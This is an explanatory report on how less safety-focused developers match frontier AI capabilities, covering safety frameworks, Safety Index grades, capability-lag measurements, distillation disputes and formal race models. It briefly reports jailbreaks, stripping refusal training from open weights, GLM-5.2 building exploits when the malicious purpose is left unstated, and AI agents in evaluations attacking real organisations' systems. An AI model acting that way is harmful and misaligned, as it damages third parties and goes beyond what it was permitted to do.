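# When less safety-focused AI developers match and release frontier capabilities

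## Rival developers, safeguards and the problem their releases pose

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Most of them use safeguards, which are measures meant to keep their models from helping criminals or doing damage by accident. They train a model to refuse certain requests, filter what users send and what the model answers, watch for abuse, limit who gets access, and guard the files that contain the model. A developer's safeguards cover only its own models, however well they are engineered. Someone who wants help breaking into a company's network can take the request to any model of similar ability, and will presumably settle on one that complies.

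The danger from a capability depends on everyone who has it, and most of all on whoever has the weakest safeguards. Any developer's model could also accidentally damage computer systems while carrying out a task, and one company's careful testing doesn't make a rival's model safer.

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because the model was skilled at building exploits, working code that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner did not permit. By September the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which has strong abilities of the same kind. It has no meaningful safeguards, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which was written for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

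### Closed and open-weight models

A safeguard's effectiveness depends partly on how the developer releases the model. Users of a closed model send their requests to the developer's service, and the model never leaves the company's computers. The company can log requests, ban accounts, quickly tighten filters or withdraw the model. It needs those powers because safeguards on closed models fail too. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many kinds of request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But once xAI or Google knows of a jailbreak, it can patch the model for every user at once.

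The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download them, run them on their own hardware and alter them. Filters on the developer's own website apply only to people who use the model there. Refusal training is stored in the weights, but users can train it out with very little expertise or money, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe*. Thousands of versions with every guardrail deliberately removed are already on Hugging Face, the website where developers share models. Copies spread quickly after a release, and the developer cannot recall them.

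Some companies are trying to restore protection with tools that run outside the model. The French developer Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A bank that runs an open-weight model for its customers may well want to install such a filter, but an attacker has no reason to.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

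Heavy safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate users, so developers need a way to decide which models require them. Many now publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. The evaluation nonprofit METR introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write a framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one.

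Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR examined has two. A model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry when it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole engineering cycle itself when connected to laboratory equipment. At that level, OpenAI wants safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

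A developer tests the model, often several times during training and again before release, and compares the results with the threshold. If the model exceeds it, the company adds the safeguards it promised or holds the model back. All twelve frameworks had some provision for safeguards at deployment and eleven for protecting the weights, but only nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

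The company that writes the framework usually also chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results. Even a strict framework creates no duty for anyone else.

### Measuring how careful a developer is

Calling a competitor "less safety-focused" is easy, so it helps to have measurements. The broadest attempt to provide them is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, mostly from public documents, benchmark results and press reports. They also sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators across six domains, using an absolute standard and weighting each indicator as they saw fit.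 The Institute averaged their grades on the American scale, on which an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
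| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

(One passage of the Index gives OpenAI a C+, with the same score of 2.28.)

The three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe, and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba, finished ahead of the American company xAI, so nationality is a poor guide to how careful a developer is. Even the top-scoring companies are careful only relative to the others. The highest grade was a C+, and in existential safety, which concerns a company's readiness to control systems that match or exceed human abilities, the top two companies got only a D+. The reviewers also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI,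 Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause unilaterally.

An overall grade combines several kinds of carefulness, and a company can be strong on one and weak on another. Published frameworks are the easiest to check. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published them, and the other four have not. But publication can mean little. At xAI, the reviewers found no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a decision about release.

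The companies differ more in how they test models before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind document their evaluations and make some effort to draw out a model's full abilities, including by testing versions without refusal training. Meta's testing is somewhat weaker. xAI's testing had "gaping holes", in one reviewer's words, with no data on whether its models could automate AI research. The remaining companies gave the reviewers little or nothing to assess. None of the nine companies ran one useful test, a trial on its flagship model to measure how much it helps real people do harm.

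Almost no company lets an independent party review its safety evaluations, and when external testers do take part, the developer sometimes pays them. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company, which is late if the worry is what a model might do before release.

Benchmark scores are available for refusals, though most of the companies have since replaced the models tested. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) collected results for six companies from Stanford's HELM Safety suite. The averages ranged from 0.84 for xAI's Grok-4 to 0.98 for OpenAI's GPT-5, out of a possible 1. They are close largely because of easier tests such as SimpleSafetyTests, on which no model scored below 0.92. Scores varied more on HarmBench, which also tests how models handle harmful requests: GPT-5 scored 0.98, Claude Sonnet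 4.5 scored 0.92, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored about 0.65, DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.47 and Grok-4 scored 0.40. The suite had no results for Z.ai or Alibaba.

Weight security is the hardest safeguard for outsiders to compare because companies rarely disclose how they protect their weights. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot assess this. This safeguard barely applies to developers that publish their weights.

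The grades rest largely on what companies choose to publish. The Institute could not verify the companies' claims and admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, so a company with good practices that publishes little would score badly. The Institute also has positions of its own. Of the ten indicators for information sharing, one rewards companies for answering the Institute's survey and another for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which is a policy view and does not protect any model from misuse. These choices don't seem to drive the ranking, however. If that domain is dropped and the other five letter grades are averaged, the top four stay in the same order and only Z.ai and Alibaba change places, and their overall scores of 0.88 and 0.87 were already too close to separate them meaningfully. The gap between the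 top three and the bottom five is too wide for disputes over single indicators to close.

### The same dangerous task, two models

A more direct comparison is to give models of roughly similar ability the same dangerous tasks and see which ones refuse. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, did this in 2026 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, which has both medical and weapons uses, and that Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

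SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on such tasks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) rates it the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of testing, and about level with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow cyber tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and clearly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that CAISI built. GLM-5.2 was therefore the weaker of the two models SaferAI compared, but this does not explain the difference in refusals, since a weaker model can decline a request just as easily.

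The result has limits. It records how the two models respond to a set of test tasks, not how many real attacks would succeed. A model that refuses everything also refuses legitimate requests, such as those from a security engineer testing her own network. And SaferAI is not wholly independent of the Index, since it supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for the grades on safety frameworks. Still, the difference between none and nearly all is very large, and it supports the conclusion of Henry Papadatos of SaferAI that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk."

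The test also shows that the Index can lag behind new releases. Its reviewers gave Z.ai a C- for current harms, better than Meta's D-, using evidence collected up to June 3. GLM-5.2 came out that month, so the grade probably rests on older models. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer questions from the news site TechCrunch. Chinese regulation may not fill the gap, because it focuses more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse of biology or hacking skills, as Graham Webster of Stanford notes.

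Developers with high safety marks have had security incidents too. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face's real systems, according to METR's investigation, reported that August. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the episode supports openness, because a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos thinks this is overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Both may be right about their own cases, because Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work during an attack and most hospitals don't.

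### GPT-2, 2019

Developers had met a mild version of the problem seven years earlier. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news, but declined to publish the full 1.5-billion-parameter version, citing the danger of misuse. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that some researchers thought this a wise precaution and others called it a publicity stunt. In May OpenAI changed course and began a "staged release", publishing larger and larger versions over several months. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told the US Congress in June that he saw this as a prototype for responsible norms. OpenAI released the full model in November.

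By then the feared harms had not appeared, and others had models that could serve as alternatives. The Decoder suggests that these alternatives partly explain OpenAI's decision to publish. If so, withholding GPT-2 gained at most nine months. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said that staging the release was not particularly useful because the work was "very easily replicable", though she acknowledged that it might set a precedent.

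For some years, rival developers' releases posed little problem. The industry concluded that developers should test a model, add safeguards and then release it. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through its own service and controlled access to it, while Meta published the weights of its LLaMA models.

The GPT-2 case is weaker evidence about withholding than its fame suggests. GPT-2 and its imitations turned out to be fairly harmless, so nobody learned how much a nine-month delay would help with a model that could do serious damage. Huyen's objection has held up better. It rests on how easily others can copy a leading model, and it is stronger the faster they can do so.

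## How quickly rivals match a leading model, and why

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the first open-weight model of similar ability, Meta's Llama 3 405B, came more than a year later. Rivals followed the next big advance faster. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the first highly capable open model of that kind. These intervals come from *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of scores on the WeirdML benchmark, where R1 still scored somewhat lower than o1-preview.

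The capability lag is the time between one developer reaching a level of capability and another matching it. During that time, a careful developer's safeguards can prevent most people from using a dangerous ability.

### Proof, papers and people

A leading model helps rivals before they know anything about how it works, because it removes much of the doubt about whether an expensive training run can pay off. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab's breakthrough makes others realise that they can do it too and pour effort into it. ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 had that effect in China. Commentators there asked why the breakthrough had not happened at home, and Chinese labs scrambled to build their own models, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues.

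Knowing that a method works, and roughly how, can be enough for a rival to build a similar model quickly. A small team of academics knew the general architecture of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, but not its training methods. Within seven months they had built a rival, RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and used perhaps half the computation. Similarly, several labs followed OpenAI's o1 with their own reasoning models within months, some using far less computation for training. Epoch's essay also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

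Rivals learn details of leading models from published papers and from researchers who gossip or change jobs. But leading labs also read the academic literature, and they can study open models as easily as anyone else. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, while the leading labs hire from everywhere and pay more. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

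Epoch points out that even a lab that understood a rival's innovations on the day of release would still have to train its own model, which might take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still use more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently can't copy everything they need.

A lab that already has a strong model can sometimes release a better one without repeating the longest step, training a new base model. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2 and used the same base model, according to its announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, the later stage in which a developer improves skills such as coding in a model that has already learned from a large body of text.

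### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models in breach of its terms. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

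Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with ordinary customers' requests. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which makes good training material for a reasoning model. It also had Claude grade answers so that the grades could guide another model's training. MiniMax mostly targeted Claude's coding and use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

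Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had sent a memo about DeepSeek to the US House select committee on China. OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions by using third-party routers to hide where requests came from. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. In the memo, OpenAI described "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work, Taipei Times (2026) reported. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

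These accusations come from the accused companies' competitors. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says industry partners saw some of the same activity on their platforms. But it did not publish the underlying records with its post, so readers cannot check the attribution. The complaint is widespread, though. In testimony to the House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood listed Google and xAI among the companies that had made it.

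Anthropic also makes the larger claim that its rivals' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It uses this claim to defend export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported. The number of exchanges can't settle whether the claim is true, because it measures how much the companies copied, not how much their models improved.

Epoch's essay roughly estimates the benefit. If each exchange contained about 10,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), 10 million exchanges would have given MiniMax around 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distill R1 into a set of smaller models, so that much data could plausibly have improved MiniMax's models a good deal. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude come to only 1.5 billion tokens. That is little for a company at the centre of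 the controversy, but it excludes whatever DeepSeek took from OpenAI.

How much compute distillation saves depends on the task. Distilling R1 into other models cut the compute needed to reach a given score by orders of magnitude on a mathematics benchmark, but only several-fold on a test of graduate-level science. There is less evidence about broad ability. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size across several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much data, but distillation was only one part of its training. Epoch concludes, while noting its uncertainty, that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold but probably not tenfold.

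The copy also has to be large enough to come close to the original's performance. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition, while a distilled version with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. A company that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task will probably still have to run reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error, on its own computers.

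Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 led the open-weight models by June, is not one of the three companies Anthropic accused of distillation, though that doesn't prove it never distilled a rival's model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* attributes Z.ai's success to being very good at its work and having developed this line of models longer than almost anyone in the industry. Just Security argues that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", which may be much truer of some companies than of others.

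Distillation raises a safety concern besides the time it saves copiers. Anthropic argues that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. In a White House memo summarised by ASIS, Michael Kratsios warned that copiers can deliberately strip out security protocols. Neither claim is a measurement, but the reasoning is plausible, because the copier chooses which outputs to train on, and someone who wants Claude's coding skill has little reason to collect its refusals.

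### Falling costs and larger budgets

Rivals would eventually catch up with today's best model even if they copied nothing, because the price of reaching any fixed level keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier with 93% accuracy on a standard test, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

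They model the process in two steps. An investment of *i* dollars buys computation *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), where *f*ₕ depends on the price of hardware. That computation produces performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ depends on how good the training algorithms are. Combining the two gives *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Both functions improve over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms need fewer operations, so the same money buys more performance every year.

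These improvements have two effects. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance requires less investment, so more developers can afford it. The "performance effect" is that every developer, including the biggest spender, gets more performance for the same investment. If all developers benefit equally from the improvements, the biggest spender still reaches each new capability first and has moved on to more advanced ones by the time the others catch up.

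The leader can move further ahead if it keeps its best algorithms secret or raises its spending faster than its rivals, as the largest investors have historically done. Its advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so nobody can lead by much. This explanation doesn't apply when a developer publishes a model's weights, since anyone who downloads them gets the capability without paying for the training.

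Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first at large developers and spread later, which gives governments some time to prepare. They also suggest that the leader's stronger model could help defend against weaker ones. But for misuse the access effect can matter more, because a criminal only needs a model that is good enough for the job, even if others have a better one.

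Falling cost on its own looks too slow to explain the lags of 2026. Hardware performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and algorithmic progress in image recognition halved the computation needed every nine months. Together, those rates would halve the cost of a given performance roughly every six and a half months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would need a little over three halvings, which takes almost two years. The sum is crude, since algorithms for language models may improve faster than those for images. Still, Epoch AI's data include a much quicker case. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5, having used about a tenth of the training compute, and it scored only slightly lower on a broad index of benchmarks. (Epoch labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative.)

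New investment also helps the followers. Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 with a market value of $7 billion, which had risen to about $65 billion by July 17, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Its 2025 revenue was $105 million, so investors are evidently paying for expected growth. Z.ai plans a second listing in Shanghai to raise more money.

Chinese developers get less computing power for their money because of American export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry, although they can rent chips abroad or smuggle them in. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In an April essay, Epoch therefore judged it unlikely that the gap between the United States and China would narrow much within two or three years, and it quoted Tang Jie of Zhipu as saying that the gap may be widening. Leading developers can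 also use their best models to speed up their research, an advantage that Epoch considered modest but expected to grow.

### Three measurements

The broadest estimate comes from Epoch, whose Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. A similar analysis found a three-month lag for January 2023 to October 2025.

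"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch refitted the index many times on resampled benchmark scores and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the comparisons. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart.

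AISI measured the gap in hacking ability alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 narrow tasks such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption, giving each model five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

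AISI also ran longer tests on simulated company networks. In one, an attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it came out. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from narrow tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. The networks also lacked the active defenders that a well-protected company would have.

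From the two sets of tests, AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The ranges overlap, and the newer one is based on two models. AISI also warns that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps it saw with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The open models were cheaper to run. At list prices, a full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

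CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 in overall ability, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks, it performed similarly to Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers, and combined the results of many benchmarks using a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. AISI, which is part of a different government, ran separate tests and reached a similar result on narrow cyber tasks, which is reassuring.

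### What GLM-5.2 refuses

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and it still refused most of them when testers added whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten tasks that required it to build exploits over up to 300 turns. Its refusals seem to depend on how a user words the request, so an attacker who doesn't state a malicious purpose can get the work done. This helps explain why SaferAI recorded no refusals on its own hacking tasks.

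GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. It resisted all 31 public attacks that attempted agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. Attacks that CAISI's automated system tailored to GLM-5.2 took longer to succeed than they did on other open-weight models, but not as long as on closed American ones.

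These results are the best case for GLM-5.2's safeguards, because CAISI left the refusal training in place and someone running the model could remove it. This caveat applies less to protection against hijacking, which the person running the model wants to keep.

### Why the figures differ

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they start counting from different dates. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index when it came out in April 2026, slightly above the 150.0 that GPT-5 scored in August 2025. Counted from GPT-5's release, the lag is more than eight months. Epoch instead counts from the last day on which the open model's score would have matched or beaten the best available model's. This gives a shorter lag because GPT-5 kept the lead for a time after its release.

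yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses the other rule with a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, the method finds the first date on which any closed model had reached an equal or higher score. GLM-5.2, with 51 points, came 3.4 months after GPT-5.4. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, had 60. A follower can therefore be a few months behind in time and a long way behind in ability, if the leader has just made a large jump.

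New models also arrive in bursts, so the lag grows by a day every day between open releases, then drops suddenly with the next one. An average over five months smooths this out, while a test of a newly released model measures the lag near its smallest. CAISI and AISI both tested GLM-5.2 soon after release.

The gap also varies by subject. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that a developer can catch up in coding and remain behind in biology. AISI says its figures support conclusions only about cyber. An earlier AISI report, from December 2025, used other organisations' data and estimated the general gap at four to eight months.

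A match on a benchmark can also overstate how close two models are. In CAISI's percentage scores, the gap between GLM-5.2 and three American models depends a lot on the choice of test.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
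| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF Archive Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The four models score nearly the same on the first two tests, mostly because the questions no longer separate strong models. GLM-5.2 falls well behind on the harder tests. Z.ai had placed its coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 19 points below Opus 4.8 on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private.

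Private tests matter because developers can tune a model to public ones, or train on the answers by accident. According to *How far behind are open models*, which compared the two kinds, public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Epoch acknowledges that its four-month figure has the same problem, and adds that leading companies don't always release their best models, so an index of released models can miss the most capable ones.

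Other errors make open models look weaker than they are. People with private tests often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Commercial use provides another check. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs behind Anthropic's revenue. A model can fall well short of parity and still be useful to legitimate customers and criminals.

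The newest estimates of the lag are longer than four months. In September 2026, Epoch found open models about seven months behind in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. On October 16, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, as level with closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. In August, Z.ai had announced a higher score than Fable 5's and GPT-5.6 Sol's on one public cyber benchmark, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The longer lag doesn't show that open models are falling further behind, because Epoch's cyber index and AISI's tests measure different things.

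All these figures measure how long followers took to match earlier frontier models. A defender in October 2026, or a developer considering a pause, would rather know how long the best current models will go unmatched. That is uncertain because it depends on how large the leaders' latest advance was, how much compute the followers can get and whether they can still distill from models that the leaders now restrict.

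## How a close rival weakens the incentive to spend on safety

Safety work takes time, staff and computing power that a developer could use to release a stronger model sooner. A developer with a long lead can accept the delay and stay ahead. When a rival is only a few months behind, the same delay may let the rival overtake it, so the developer has a reason to test less. Researchers have studied this pressure with formal models since at least 2013, and the models give fairly clear predictions of when it should be strong. The evidence about what companies have done is less complete.

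### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

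Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by dropping enough precautions to make up the gap, which means choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is what winning is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, or *s*(1 − *e*) on average. The follower therefore undercuts the leader if

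*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*),

which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. A leader who wants to stay in front can't be more careful than that and gains nothing by being less careful, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1. This is the same formula that Armstrong and his co-authors give.

With an enmity of 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses *s* = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the lead shrinks to 0.05, the leader chooses *s* = 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. A leader ahead by 0.5 or more takes every precaution.

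Both teams are worse off in a close race than they would be if both took full precautions. With a lead of 0.05, the race is worth 0.1 to the leader and 0.05 to the follower. If both took full precautions, the leader would still win, and the race would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the follower. But if only the leader took full precautions, the follower could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.95. In equilibrium the follower never wins and never causes a disaster, but the leader still cuts corners on safety because the follower could otherwise overtake it by doing so.

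The model assumes that both teams fear a disaster equally, so it poorly fits a rival that cares less about safety. A follower that ignored the risk of disaster would drop every precaution if this let it win, so the leader could stay ahead only by keeping *s* at or below Δ. At an enmity of 0.5, this halves the leader's safety, from 0.4 to 0.2 with the larger lead and from 0.1 to 0.05 with the smaller one. A close rival with ordinary caution is enough to weaken the leader's incentive to spend on safety, and a careless one weakens it further.

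The numbers are only illustrative. Nobody knows how to convert a four-month lag into a value of Δ, which depends on how much speed a team gains by skipping precautions. The model also has one race, one winner and one decision about safety, whereas real developers sell competing AI systems at the same time and can change their precautions with each release.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and his co-authors also assign each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. When µ is small, the teams differ little in capability and can gain a lot by taking risks. Raising µ or lowering enmity always reduces the danger.

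They then compared what happens when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. The table shows the average chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with *e* and µ both set to 0.5.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

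The danger is always lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, and with more teams the top two are usually closer, so adding teams increases the danger. Adding teams also increases the danger when capabilities are unknown, unless µ is so large that teams take every precaution anyway. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the risks. If µ is large, adding teams can then reduce the danger slightly, because a weak team becomes less likely to win. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest encouraging groups to merge.

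A related model in *To regulate or not* (2019) gives another reason to worry about the number of competitors. Its teams follow fixed strategies, and some always skip precautions. A larger group is more likely to include at least one such team, which then wins the race. This model is closer to the situation of a careful developer with many competitors, since one careless company is enough to change the result.

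Today's developers are probably nearest to the case in which everyone's capability is public, since they can benchmark each other's models within hours of release. They know less about their competitors' unreleased models.

### Models with safety research and repeated choices

In a model built by Robert Trager and four co-authors, better safety tools often fail to solve the problem, even if they make precautions cheap. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager on an interactive version, explains how this happens. After a safety breakthrough, a company can build the same AI model as before at lower risk, or build a more powerful one and accept more risk. Competition pushes it towards the more powerful one. This is called risk compensation, and it may also happen with seatbelts and bicycle helmets. People usually lose only part of the added safety this way, but competing companies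 can lose all of it.

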